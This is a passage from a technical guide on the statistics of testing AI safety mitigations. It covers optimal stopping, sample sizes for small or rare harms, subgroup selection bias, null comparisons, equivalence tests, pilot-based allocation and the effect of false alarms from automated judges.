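Testers can also stop sampling once their estimate is precise enough, whatever the result is. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for evaluations that run each test item several times. Optstop calculates a 97% credible interval, a range that contains the true score with 97% probability given the data and the statistical model's assumptions. It stops running an item when that item's interval is narrow enough, and stops running a whole group of items when the group's interval is narrow enough. A second rule stops sampling when more data barely narrows the interval.

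This avoids the main danger of repeated checks, because the tester is not waiting for a favourable result. It also differs from choosing the most informative items, because every item stays eligible. The tester should run the items in random order, so the ones tested before optstop stops are a random sample of the group. Pilditch warns that choosing items adaptively could invalidate the stopping decisions.

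Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, with about 200 items planned to run ten times each and a target width of 5 percentage points. The evaluations ran in full while optstop recorded when it would have stopped. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, and the scores at those stopping points differed from the full results by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. The savings were smaller for yes-or-no scores (59% to 84%) than for continuous ones, where each run provides more information. Pilditch notes that the savings also depend on the generous starting plan. An evaluation with fewer planned repetitions would have less to cut.

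A narrow interval can still be inaccurate. In a simulation of yes-or-no scores, intervals with a nominal level of 94% contained the true value about 80% of the time. Pilditch says that optstop guarantees the width of the interval but not how often it contains the true value.

The risk is greatest for rare events, because an item that has never produced one can look precisely measured. With a uniform prior, about 80 harmless responses in a row narrow a prompt's interval to 5 points. A prompt that draws a harmful response 1% of the time would produce such a run about 44% of the time. To guard against this, optstop multiplies the width by five when the estimated score is below 1%. The same prompt would then need about 415 harmless responses in a row to reach the same width, which would happen only about 1.5% of the time.

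The safeguard applies to scores near zero but not to scores near 100%, so a tester measuring harm should count a harmful response as 1 and a safe one as 0. With the opposite scoring, a system that is rarely harmful would score close to 100%, and optstop would stop without the safeguard. None of the nine settings had a score below 1%, so they did not test the safeguard, although Pilditch checked it separately.

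AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends trying the tool on a completed evaluation, then running it in the background of a new one, before letting it stop runs. For a mitigation, the trial should include both arms and check the estimated effect as well as the two scores. An error of 0.6 points in each score would be harmless on most exams, but if the two errors went in opposite directions, the estimated effect would be off by 1.2 points, more than half of the 2-point effect among high-risk conversations.

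The tester would also have to apply the stopping rule to the difference between the arms and require a much narrower interval. An interval 5 points wide is too wide to distinguish a harm rate of 5% from one of 3%, and it is 250 times the average effect in the invented population.

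## What happens when the effect is small

Measuring a small effect requires a narrow interval, which takes a large sample even where harm is common enough to observe. The table shows the sample sizes needed in the high-risk conversations of the invented population, where the harm rate without the mitigation is 5%.

| Harm rate, on | Effect | Conversations per arm | Clinician hours, both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
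| 3% | 2 points | 1,500 | 250 |
| 4% | 1 point | 6,700 | 1,100 |
| 4.5% | 0.5 points | 28,400 | 4,700 |
| 4.9% | 0.1 points | 739,000 | 123,000 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the required sample size, as the formula in the first section implies. The increase here is slightly more than fourfold because a smaller effect also means a higher variance with the mitigation on.

The square in that formula also limits how much a better sampling design can help. Neyman allocation made the test on the whole invented population 2.3 times as efficient, but for a fixed budget that lowers the smallest detectable effect only by a factor of √2.3, or about 1.5. The 22.9% saving in labels that Liu and colleagues found would lower that effect by about 12%. To detect an effect a tenth as large, a tester would need a design 100 times as efficient.

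A larger sample does not reduce systematic errors, such as a grader that raises more false alarms when the mitigation is on. These errors matter more when the effect is small.

### What ensemble spread measures

Models trained on the same results can give widely different estimates of the mitigation's effect, even when the effect is nearly the same across all conversations. With n conversations of one kind in each arm, the estimated effect has a variance of about [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)]/n. This variance depends on how noisy the outcomes are and how many conversations the tester has seen, and hardly at all on whether the mitigation works. The table gives four invented kinds of conversation and assumes that the spread of the models' estimates matches this variance.

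| Kind of conversation | Harm rate, off | Harm rate, on | Tested per arm | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 50% | 50% | 100 | 7.1 points |
| Eating disorders | 5% | 5% | 25 | 6.2 points |
| Debt | 5% | 5% | 100 | 3.1 points |
| Self-harm | 5% | 3% | 100 | 2.8 points |

The mitigation works only in the conversations about self-harm, which have the lowest spread. A tester who prioritized topics with the highest spread would start with medication, need 5,000 conversations in each arm to reduce the spread of the estimated effect to 1 point, and find that the effect there is close to zero.

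Supporters can reply that spread is meant to measure the tester's uncertainty, and that 25 conversations per arm are too few to show much about the effect on eating disorder conversations. This is a fair defence if an effect of 6 points is plausible. But if the tester has good reason to think that effects differ by only a point or two between kinds of conversation, a spread of 6 points greatly overstates the uncertainty. Models that pull each kind's estimate towards the overall average would produce a smaller spread, which would be a better guide to the uncertainty.

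### Why the most promising groups disappoint

Suppose the true effect varies between kinds of conversation with a standard deviation of s, and each estimate is the true effect plus an independent error with a standard deviation of e. The variance of the estimates is then s² + e². Their covariance with the true effects is s², because the errors are unrelated to the true effects. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives:

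correlation between true and estimated effects = s / √(s² + e²)

If s is 1 point and e is 5 points, the correlation between the estimates and the true values is 0.20. The tenth of kinds with the highest estimates would appear to be about 9 points above average, but their true advantage would be about 0.3 points. The real share of the apparent advantage is s²/(s² + e²), which here is 1/26.

The next table shows how this changes with more data when harm rates are near 5% and s is 1 point. The figures use a normal approximation for the estimates, which is rough in the first row because the tester would expect only about two harms per kind in each arm.

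| Tested per arm, each kind | Error (e) | Correlation | Top tenth, apparent advantage | Top tenth, true advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 5.0 points | 0.20 | 9.0 points | 0.3 points |
| 100 | 3.1 points | 0.31 | 5.7 points | 0.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0 points | 0.72 | 2.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 0.96 | 1.8 points | 1.7 points |

Looking only at significant results exaggerates effects. If the true effect is as large as its standard error, only about 17% of tests find a significant reduction, and the estimates from those tests average 2.5 times the true effect. With 80% power, the significant estimates average only about 1.1 times the true effect.

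The simplest remedy is to measure the selected groups again on new conversations. If that isn't possible, the tester can multiply each group's measured distance from the average by s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the groups' true values and e is the standard error of each measurement. This removes the expected exaggeration if s is known.

Confirming that a mitigation affects two groups differently takes much more data than measuring its average effect. If a tester splits the sample in half, each half's estimate has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and the difference between the halves has four times the variance. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times the sample, and detecting a difference half as large takes 16 times. This is one reason the absence of significant subgroup differences on Nextdoor is only weak evidence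 that the subgroups responded alike.

Researchers have also tried to limit how many people a study wrongly names as benefiting. Duan, Wasserman and Ramdas (2021), in *Interactive identification of individuals with positive treatment effect while controlling false discoveries*, point out that a subgroup such as women under 40 can show a benefit when only a tenth of its members, those aged 18 to 20, respond to the treatment. In their method, an analyst sees everyone's outcomes and features but not who received the treatment, and strikes people who seem unlikely to benefit from a list of candidates. The treatment has no effect on some of those who remain. Their estimated effects are no more likely to be positive than negative, because a coin flip decided who was treated. The negative estimates on the list therefore indicate how many of the positive ones are false:

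estimated share of false discoveries = (negative estimates + 1) / positive estimates

A list with 50 positive estimates and 9 negative ones has an estimated share of 20%. The analyst removes people from the list until the share falls to a chosen limit, then reports the remaining people with positive estimates. The limit holds on average no matter how the analyst chooses whom to remove.

When the effect on a yes-or-no harm is small, this method would usually identify nobody. About 51% of the estimates in the high-risk conversations would favour the mitigation, because most conversations are harmless in either arm and the sign of the estimate then depends only on the coin flip. The estimated share of false discoveries would therefore be about 96%.

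### Sampling where a mistake would cost most

The sign-error rule selects units for which the models leave it unclear whether the mitigation helps or harms. If the true effect is zero, more testing cannot resolve this, because more data narrows the spread of the estimates but also moves their mean towards zero. The calculated probability of a wrong sign therefore averages about 25% however large the sample. For high-risk conversations with a true effect of 2 points, about 520 conversations per arm would typically reduce that probability to 5%. For an effect of 0.1 points, it would take about 255,000. The rule therefore keeps selecting units where the mitigation makes almost no difference, such as the fourth candidate in the earlier example.

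Chen, Ascarza and Netzer (2024), in *Policy-Aware Experimentation*, avoid this by taking into account how much a wrong decision would cost. They studied companies deciding which customers should get a promotion. For each customer, every model in an ensemble estimates the promotion's effect τ, and the company compares the average estimate with the promotion's cost c. The score is:

expected loss = average over models of |τ − c| × (1 if the model would reverse the decision, otherwise 0)

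For a mitigation, c could be the smallest reduction in harm that justifies the extra refusals or warnings. If the estimates are normally distributed and centred on c, the expected loss is about 0.4 times their standard deviation. That is 2 points when the standard deviation is 5 points, and 0.04 points once testing has reduced it to 0.1. The tester then moves on to other units, even though the right decision is still unclear, because a wrong decision would make almost no difference.

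For normally distributed estimates with equal spread, the score is highest for customers whose estimated effects are at the threshold. Chen and colleagues say it is highest for customers whose estimated effects are near the threshold but not at it. Their description fits customers' true effects instead, because with normal errors, the loss from mistaken decisions peaks when the true effect is about three-quarters of a standard error from the threshold.

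The company draws the first batch of customers at random and fills later batches with those who have the highest expected loss. It assigns the promotion at random in every batch. In simulations with 100,000 customers, the method did well when few customers were near the threshold. In one case, 5,000 customers chosen this way led to better decisions than 10,000 under either competing design. When most customers were near the threshold, the method had no advantage, and with fewer than 10,000 customers it could do worse than random sampling.

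Chen and colleagues also replayed the method on a telecommunications company's experiment with 374,051 customers. The company had offered free international calling credit, which reduced spending on average because some customers would have paid for those calls. Decisions based on 10,000 customers chosen by the method were more profitable on average than decisions based on 50,000 random ones. The advantage was inconsistent across repetitions. When both approaches sampled 10,000 customers, the method beat random sampling in about three-quarters of 100 repetitions, and when both sampled 50,000, it did so in about 60%.

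A second dataset, from Starbucks, is closer to a mitigation test because its outcome was whether the customer bought anything, and few did. The method did no better than random sampling when the researchers assumed the promotion included no discount. When they assumed a 50% discount, 30,000 customers chosen over many batches did as well as 50,000 random ones.

These results suggest that the rule would gain little for a mitigation that has almost no downside and whose effects are all close to zero, because most users would be near the threshold. It should help more if the mitigation has a real downside and does nothing for most users but a lot for a few. In either case, the tester cannot report a simple average from the chosen users as the average effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in a footnote.

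### A small average with a large effect inside it

A mitigation with a small average effect can still have a large effect on some kinds of conversation. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds, all with a harm rate of 20%. The mitigation cuts the rate to 10% in five of them and does nothing in the other 95. The average effect is only 0.5 percentage points, and detecting it in a random sample takes about 100,000 conversations per arm. A sample drawn only from the five affected kinds would need about 200 per arm.

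The tester does not know which five kinds respond, but a pilot can narrow the candidates. With about 130 conversations of each kind per arm, the estimates have a standard error of about 5 points. The ten kinds with the highest estimates would include three or four of the five that respond, and their true average effect would be about 3.5 points, instead of 0.5 across all kinds. A second sample from only those ten kinds needs about 1,900 conversations per arm. The two stages together use about 30,000 conversations, compared with 200,000 for the random test. They can show that the mitigation works for some conversations, but they do not give a precise estimate of the average effect.

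How much a tester gains from searching for groups depends on how the effect is distributed across kinds of users and inputs, which is hard to learn from a small pilot. The tester can estimate the variance of the true effects, s², by subtracting the error variance, e², from the variance of the pilot's estimates. Suppose there are 100 kinds, s is 1 point and e is 5 points. The expected variance of the estimates is then 26, but the observed variance would typically differ from this by almost 4 through chance. If the effect were the same for every kind, the expected variance would be 25, so the pilot could not distinguish the two cases.

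Li, Dasarathy and Berisha (2025), in *Matched-Pair Experimental Design with Active Learning*, combine the search for responsive people with a test of whether a treatment works at all. After a small random start, their design repeats five steps:

1. Choose a person at random from those for whom at least one of ten classifiers predicts a large benefit.
2. Find someone with similar features, and randomly decide which of the two gets the treatment.
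3. Label the pair 1 if the treated person's outcome is better by at least a chosen amount, and 0 otherwise.
4. Update a betting test like the one in the previous section, and stop if it shows an effect.
5. Retrain the ten classifiers on resampled versions of the results.

The first step includes people on whom the classifiers disagree and people they all expect to benefit. If the treatment does nothing for anyone, the chance of a false positive stays below the chosen level, such as 5%, because a coin flip still decides who in each pair is treated. Li and colleagues also prove, for an idealised version of the design, that the enrolled group will very probably include everyone with a large benefit. The enrolled group also narrows to those people after fewer tests than random enrolment would need.

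In a simulation where the treatment helped one person in eight, the design detected the effect in 76% of runs with a budget of 500, compared with 18% for random enrolment. The gain was smaller on data from trials of riluzole, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. With a budget of 400, the design detected the effect in 79% of runs, compared with 67% for random enrolment. The design also identified more of the people who benefit than τ-BALD did, but it should miss fewer people anyway because it enrols anyone favoured by one classifier in ten.

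The design assumes that the treatment makes nobody worse off, but a tester can't take that for granted with a mitigation. It also assumes a numerical outcome with normally distributed noise. If harm is instead recorded as yes or no, a pair gets the label 1 only when the untreated conversation is harmful and the treated one is not. Even in the five responsive kinds above, only 18% of pairs would get that label. Li and colleagues define the group they want to find as the people for whom the label 1 is more likely than not, so none of those conversations would qualify. Well-trained classifiers would predict 0 for every conversation, and the design would end up selecting at random. It would work better with a severity score or the average of many responses to the same prompt.

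### Comparing a system with itself

With any of these designs, a flaw in the evaluation can look like a small effect. One way to check for this is to run a null pair, which compares a system with itself, like the null test in the first section. The measured difference shows how large an effect the procedure can produce on its own.

In *TRACE*, Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to follow a person described in words. Further training made it follow more persistently, but when similar-looking people were nearby, it also raised the share of episodes ending in a collision from 11.0% to 13.8%. The researchers then added a gate that slows the robot when it predicts a high risk of collision. The gate changed fewer than 2% of the robot's steps and lowered the collision rate by 3.96 percentage points.

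However, three evaluations of one unchanged version of the robot on the same 1,380 episodes gave collision rates of 14.1%, 13.5% and 12.8%, because its calculations on graphics processors were not exactly repeatable.

Lyu and colleagues tested a more realistic gate that relied on a detector working from camera images, whereas the original gate used the simulator's perfect information about where people were. The new gate appeared to lower the collision rate by 1.09 points (p = .004), but a wrongly configured gate that acted on only 0.18% of steps appeared to lower it by 1.07 points. The researchers had also run every evaluation with the gate after the one without it, so any drift in the results over time would look like an effect of the gate.

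They repeated the test with both arms running at the same time on the same machines, and added two null pairs. The table shows the pooled results.

| Comparison | Change in collision rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original gate | −3.77 points | −4.67 to −2.90 |
| Gate with camera-based detector | −0.22 points | −0.96 to 0.52 |
| Null pairs | −0.29 points | −1.52 to 0.98 |

The original gate's effect held up, and collisions fell in all five training runs. The camera-based gate's effect was no larger than the difference between identical systems, so Lyu and colleagues reported it as unresolved. In another setting, with ambiguous instructions, a 0.59-point reduction (p = .043) shrank to 0.06 points when they ran both arms together.

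The original p-value of .004 was misleading because it reflected the choice of episodes but not differences between one evaluation and the next. The same problem could arise in a chatbot test if judges became stricter over time, or if the company updated its software between the two arms. A tester can guard against this by mixing conversations from both arms in random order and not telling the judges which arm each came from.

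Two null pairs are too few to measure the background variation well. Their differences were −1.38 and +0.80 points, and the pooled interval is 2.5 points wide. When a test depends on a small difference, it would be better to run about as many null pairs as real comparisons.

### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A non-significant result does not show that the mitigation has no effect. Suppose a tester compares 500 high-risk conversations per arm and finds a harm rate of 5% in both. The 95% interval for the effect runs from −2.7 to 2.7 points, so the mitigation could still be preventing 40% of the harm.

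Showing that an effect is negligible requires an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the tester chooses a margin, the largest effect too small to matter. The test then has to reject the possibilities that the mitigation reduces or increases harm by at least the margin. With a 5% threshold for each, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval lies between minus and plus the margin. In the example, that interval runs from −2.3 to 2.3 points, so the test would fail with a margin of 1 point. With 10,000 conversations per arm and the same harm rates, the interval would run from −0.5 to 0.5 points and the test would pass.

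If the mitigation truly has no effect, the sample needed for an 80% chance of passing is:

n per arm = 8.56 × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / margin²

At a harm rate of 5%, showing that an effect is absent to within a margin of 1 percentage point takes about 8,100 conversations per arm, and a margin of half a point takes about 32,500. Detecting an effect as large as the margin takes slightly fewer conversations.

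Lyu and colleagues did not run an equivalence test, but their interval for the camera-based gate implies a 90% interval of about −0.84 to 0.40 points. They could have called the effect negligible if they had chosen a margin of 1 point in advance, but with a margin of half a point they could not have ruled out a useful reduction.

The developer should set the margin according to how many harms it is willing to overlook. A margin of one percentage point among the high-risk conversations equals 100 harms per million conversations in the whole population, half of what the mitigation prevents. If the mitigation is meant to make a system cheaper or less restrictive without making it more dangerous, only an increase in harm matters, so the tester can drop the half of the test that checks for a decrease.

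Poor judging can make an equivalence test too easy to pass. If judges miss half of the harms in both arms, the measured effect is half the true effect, so the tester should also halve the margin. Opposite effects in different groups can cancel out in the average, so the tester needs a separate margin and enough data for each group that matters.

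## What happens when the harm is rare

Collecting enough data for each group is hardest when harm is rare, because a small sample often contains no harm. Suppose a tester starts with a pilot of 500 random conversations from the invented population, all with the mitigation off. The expected number of harms is 0.35, and the chance of finding none is (1 − 0.000698)⁵⁰⁰, or about 71%.

The rule of three gives the highest harm rate that remains plausible after such a result, which is about 3/n if n trials produce no events and the bound is set at 95% confidence. If the event rate is p, the chance of no events is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small and falls to about 5% when pn reaches 3. After 500 harmless conversations, the bound is 0.6%, or 6,000 harms per million, nearly nine times the true figure. The tester cannot distinguish this system from one that is perfectly safe or one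 that is several times as dangerous.

The bound also assumes that the judge notices every harm. If the judge catches only one harm in five, 500 conversations without a flag give an upper bound of 3%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated judges for AI agents that handle transactions, reports a batch in which the judge flagged nothing. No statistical correction can recover the true defect rate from such a result, because there are no flags to correct.

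### When the estimated variance is zero

If every outcome in a group's pilot is harmless, the estimated standard deviation is zero. A tester who puts that estimate into Neyman's formula will never sample the group again, so no later result can correct the mistake.

A random pilot of 500 would typically contain five high-risk conversations and 495 ordinary ones. The table shows what the formula would do next.

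| Harms in the pilot | Chance | Main sample |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | Undefined (zero divided by zero) |
| Only in high-risk conversations | 20% | All high-risk |
| Only in ordinary conversations | 7% | All ordinary |
| In both groups | 2% | Some of each |

If the whole main sample is high-risk, the tester learns nothing more about harm in ordinary conversations. If it is all ordinary, the tester will probably conclude that the mitigation does nothing, because the sample excludes the group that benefits. Only about one pilot in 50 leads to a sample that includes both groups.

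Ensemble spread fails in a similar way. Testers often build an ensemble by bootstrapping, training each model on a different resample of the pilot, drawn with replacement. If the pilot contains no harm, neither does any resample, so every model predicts almost no harm with the mitigation on or off and estimates an effect near zero. The true standard error of the harm rate among five high-risk conversations is about 10 percentage points, but the ensemble spread there is close to zero, so the rule does not favor sampling more of them.

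There is a 25% chance that the pilot contains exactly one harm. If it does, each resample includes the harmful conversation with probability 1 − (1 − 1/500)⁵⁰⁰, or 0.63. About 37% of the models train without it, 37% train on one copy, and the rest train on two or more. The spread depends almost entirely on how many copies each model received, so the rule will select conversations that resemble this one. That is useful if the conversation was high-risk, which it would be 72% of the time. Otherwise, the tester uses the next batch on conversations that resemble an ordinary one in which harm occurred by chance.

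Adding more random conversations improves precision slowly. *Scale-invariant Optimal Sampling for Rare-events Data with Sparse Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when events are rare, the precision of a fitted model depends mainly on the number of events, not the size of the dataset. A random sample of 100,000 conversations with the mitigation off would contain about 70 harms, and a model fitted to those 70 and a much smaller set of harmless conversations could be nearly as precise as one fitted to the full sample. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting can produce more harms from the same number of responses, but Lam and Meesena warn that such methods can perform very poorly unless they are tuned to the problem.

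### What small pilots cost

Statisticians have studied the closely related problem of how to use a pilot to divide the main sample between the two arms. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, compare an even split with one based on the pilot's estimated standard deviations. They prove that using the pilot can at best halve the variance, which shortens the confidence interval by about 30%, but can increase the variance without limit. Their version returns to an even split when an arm shows no variation, but an estimate that is far too small, though not zero, still leaves an arm with almost no data.

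The risk depends on kurtosis, which is high when rare extreme values account for much of the variation. In a savings experiment in the Philippines that Cai and Rafi use as an example, changes in bank balances after 12 months were about three times as variable among people offered a special account as among people who received only marketing. That difference should favour an uneven split, but because a few people had very large changes, a pilot would have needed about 475 participants for a split based on it to beat an even one.

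The kurtosis of a rare yes-or-no harm is roughly one divided by the harm rate, or about 1,400 in the invented population with the mitigation off, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. By Cai and Rafi's comparison, the tester would need a pilot of roughly 60,000 conversations to match an even split. Even a perfect split would reduce the variance by only 0.7%, so there is no point in trying to improve on an even one.

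How the sample is divided between groups of conversations matters more, because their standard deviations differ 14-fold. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, tested several allocation rules in simulations based on four field experiments. With a pilot of 30, the plug-in rule, which treats the pilot's estimates as exact, had an infinite average loss in six of nine settings because it sometimes left an arm empty. In a design with separate groups, the plug-in rule increased the variance by an average of 72% over the best possible allocation, while ignoring the pilot increased it by at most 5.6%.

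Yamin's alternative computes a confidence interval for each arm's standard deviation and applies Neyman's formula to the midpoints. When the pilot provides little information, both intervals are wide, so their midpoints are similar and the split stays nearly even. With a pilot of 500, a version for separate groups gained 47% of the possible improvement, compared with 31% for the plug-in rule.

Yamin also recommends a total pilot size of about n^(2/3) for an experiment with n observations, which is about 6,000 conversations for a randomised test of 470,000. The two arms of that pilot would together contain about three or four harms, too few to reveal much about where harm occurs.

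### Updating after every conversation

A tester could instead update the allocation throughout the experiment. *Logarithmic Neyman Regret for Adaptive Estimation of the Average Treatment Effect* shows how this can fail immediately. If the first conversation with the mitigation on is harmless and the first with it off is harmful, the plug-in rule assigns every later conversation to the arm with the mitigation off. The paper's remedy is to keep each arm's assignment probability above a minimum that shrinks as data accumulate.

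The minimum prevents the worst failure but does not make learning fast. The paper bounds how long the experiment must run before the rule stops relying on the minimum. When the two arms have similar harm rates, making harm ten times rarer makes that bound about 180 times longer, ignoring logarithmic terms. The paper finds that the bound is nearly exact for some populations.

*Clip-OGD* (Dai, Gradu and Harshaw, 2023) uses a more gradual rule. It starts with an even split between the arms and, after each outcome, shifts the probability of assignment in the direction that should reduce the variance. A harmless conversation does not shift it, so a long run without harm would leave the split unchanged. In a test of 470,000 conversations, an early harm would shift the probability by about 1.2 percentage points towards the arm where it occurred, and neither arm's probability could fall below about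 10%, even at the end of the test.

Dai and colleagues simulated the rule using data from an Egyptian trial of insurance for small businesses. The rule needed about 4,000 participants to match an even split, although the outcome was an amount of money, which varies much more than a rare harm. Their theory also assumes that outcomes do not shrink toward zero as the experiment grows. *Stronger Neyman Regret Guarantees for Adaptive Experimental Design* (2025) proves that a variant of the rule learns faster, but under a stricter assumption.

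The same simulations showed a weakness of fixed pilots. When Dai and colleagues swapped the treated and untreated outcomes of the first 100 participants, a design that used early results to set the later allocation did worse than an even split, even in large samples. A pilot run during an unusual week of traffic could mislead a tester in the same way.

### Replacing the zeros

Testers can estimate risk from prior information, such as past incidents or results from a similar product. A rough guess is often good enough, because the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the harm rate. Suppose a tester guesses correctly for ordinary conversations but estimates harm rates of 0.5% and 0.3% for high-risk ones, ten times too low. Neyman allocation would then give the high-risk group 4% of the sample instead of 12%, and the test would need about 115,000 conversations per arm. If the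 guess were ten times too high, the test would need about 109,000. Both figures are close to the 100,000 needed with perfect information and less than half the 235,000 needed with random sampling.

Smoothing also works without a guess about each group. The tester adds half a harmful conversation and half a harmless one to each group's pilot results. If a pilot with five high-risk and 495 ordinary conversations found no harm, the smoothed harm rates would be 8.3% for the high-risk group and 0.1% for the ordinary group. The high-risk group would get 8% of the sample, and the test would need about 102,000 conversations per arm.

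That result is partly luck, because smoothing treats any group with few pilot results as potentially dangerous. It would have given the same 8% to a harmless topic that made up 1% of conversations. But if that topic were no riskier than the rest, oversampling it would require only about 7% more conversations than random sampling to reach the same precision.

An ensemble needs a similar adjustment. If each model starts with a prior that treats every harm rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the estimated rate has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points after five harmless conversations and 0.2 points after 495. A tester who samples where the spread is largest would then choose high-risk conversations, because the models would remain uncertain about them.

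Testers can also replace the yes-or-no outcome with a graded severity score. If judges rate 10% of conversations as at least mildly concerning, a pilot of 500 would contain about 50 such conversations, compared with an expected 0.35 harms. Testers can use the scores to choose where to sample and still report the reweighted rate of actual harm.

This works only if mild problems occur in the same kinds of conversation as serious ones. Reporting severity as the main result is riskier, because a mitigation could lower the average score by removing mild problems without preventing any serious harm. Cai and Rafi's warning about kurtosis still applies if a few extreme scores account for most of the variation.

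### Keeping part of the sample random

A tester with a confident but wrong idea of where harm occurs needs another safeguard, which is to draw part of the sample at random. Suppose that each draw has an even chance of using a uniform random choice or the selection rule. If u is a unit's probability under the random choice and s is its probability under the rule, its weight relative to an ordinary average is:

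weight = u / (½u + ½s) ≤ 2

The weight cannot exceed 2 because s is never negative. This also limits the variance. With y equal to 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, and p the harm rate, the variance of one weighted outcome is:

variance = Σ u²y² / (½u + ½s) − p² ≤ 2p − p²

One random draw has a variance of p − p², where p is the probability of harm. When harm is rare, p² is negligible, so the mixture has at most about twice the variance of random sampling, however badly the selection rule performs.

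In the invented population, a tester who draws half of the sample at random and half by the correct Neyman allocation needs about 105,000 conversations per arm, only 5% more than with Neyman allocation alone. The tester needs about 158,000 if the targeted half consists entirely of high-risk conversations, and about 470,000 if a useless selection rule fills that half with conversations that could never be harmful. A smaller random share gives less protection against a poor selection rule. With a tenth of the sample random, weights can reach 10 and the variance can be up to about ten times that of random sampling.

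The tester still needs a large sample to find harms that nobody predicted. The random half of a batch of 1,000 contains 500 conversations, so, like the original pilot, it has a 71% chance of including no harm.

*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar safeguard to measure an AI system's worst results. It estimates the average outcome in the worst fraction of runs, such as the worst 10%. The evaluator can restart a multi-step process at any point and must decide how often to sample each step. After a pilot, the method samples a step more often if its randomness strongly influences the worst outcomes.

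If the pilot misses a rare failure, an important step can look irrelevant. The anchored version therefore averages the influence-based allocation with one based on how often runs reach each step. Every step gets at least half its share under either allocation, so the variance is at most about twice that of the better one. This does not protect a step that gets too small a share under both.

Bourigault and colleagues tested the method on language models that repeatedly reviewed their own answers to 50 exam questions. With six calls per run, the version without the anchor had a squared error 38% and 77% higher than uniform sampling's for two of the six models. With the anchor, the squared error was 6% to 9% of uniform sampling's for all six. Across the tests, the 90th percentile of the ratio of the variance to the lowest achievable variance fell from 136 without the anchor to 5.8 with it.

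They developed the anchor after seeing these failures, then fixed its design before testing it on new financial questions. The anchor again beat uniform sampling, but for one model, sampling complete runs did better still, because errors were so rare that pilot samples seldom contained any. Their proofs also assume a fixed system and a growing sample, so they don't cover events that become increasingly rare.

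Focusing on the worst conversations would not help in the invented population. Fewer than 0.1% of conversations are harmful, so the worst 10% would include every harmful one and have a harm rate exactly ten times the overall rate. Bourigault and colleagues prove that when failures are this rare, the best allocation for the worst outcomes is also the best for the average.

### False alarms

A judge's mistakes also matter more when harm is rare. Suppose an automated judge catches 90% of harms and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations in both arms. Per million conversations, it flags 628 real harms and 9,993 harmless conversations with the mitigation off, and 448 real harms and 9,995 harmless conversations with it on. The expected difference of 178 flags is fairly close to the true difference of 200 harms, but chance variation in the false alarms easily hides it.

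| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Conversations per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 235,000 |
| 90% | 0% | 261,000 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 309,000 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 746,000 |
| 100% | 1% | 4.2 million |
| 90% | 1% | 5.2 million |

Wrongly flagging 1% of harmless conversations multiplies the required sample size by about 18, while missing a tenth of the harms raises it by only 11%. In the invented population, that false-positive rate would also make the measured harm rate about 15 times the true one. Dobi and colleagues, working at Pinterest, also find that false positives dominate the error when violations are rare. They add that their false positives are usually borderline content, so an inflated figure still reflects something about users' experience.

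False alarms can also distort how the sample is chosen. If the tester calculated Neyman allocation from this judge's labels, high-risk conversations would get about 2% of the sample instead of 12%, because the false alarms make outcomes in ordinary conversations look much more variable. False alarms matter far less in a test restricted to high-risk conversations, where real harms outnumber them. The same judge would raise the required sample for that test only from 1,500 conversations per arm to about 2,150.

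Noisy labels can also make a good filter look bad. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) considers a disease that affects 10% of patients. If a language model wrongly labels 10% of healthy patients as ill, a perfect diagnostic tool appears to detect only about 53% of cases. In the invented population with the mitigation off, a perfect filter would catch only 6% of the conversations the judge labeled harmful.

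### Why a correction is not enough

If the tester knows the judge's sensitivity r and false-positive rate f, a standard formula corrects the harm rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives it as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which can be written as:

estimated harm rate = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

For the difference between the arms, this means dividing by r − f, which increases the standard error in the same proportion as the estimate, so the test still needs 5.2 million conversations per arm.

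The judge's error rates are also hard to measure precisely enough. If people checked 1,000 harmless conversations and found that the judge had flagged ten, the estimated false-positive rate would be 1%, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. That error is more than four times the true harm rate, so the corrected harm rate could easily be negative. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected rate, so the tester can at least see how uncertain it is.

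Estimating the judge's sensitivity requires examples of real harm. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small set of human-labelled cases to estimate the judge's error rates, then adjusts the failure rate that a system must stay below to pass. If the labelled set were 1,000 random conversations with the mitigation off, it would have an even chance of containing no harm, in which case the tester could not calculate sensitivity. The labelled set therefore needs extra harmful cases, collected from high-risk conversations or past incidents.

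### When checking the flagged cases works

A tester can remove most of the false alarms by having people review everything the judge flags. If the reviewers are accurate, the test needs about 261,000 conversations per arm, the same as with a judge that misses a tenth of the harms and never raises a false alarm. The reviewers would read about 5,500 flagged conversations across both arms. At five minutes each, that would take about 460 hours, compared with 39,000 hours if people read every conversation in the random test.

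Reviewers who check only flagged cases still don't see the harms that the judge missed. The relative reduction is still correct if the judge's sensitivity is the same in both arms. Reviewers would confirm 628 harms per million conversations with the mitigation off and 448 with it on, which gives the true reduction of 29%. To get the absolute reduction, the tester has to divide the difference of 180 by the judge's sensitivity of 0.9.

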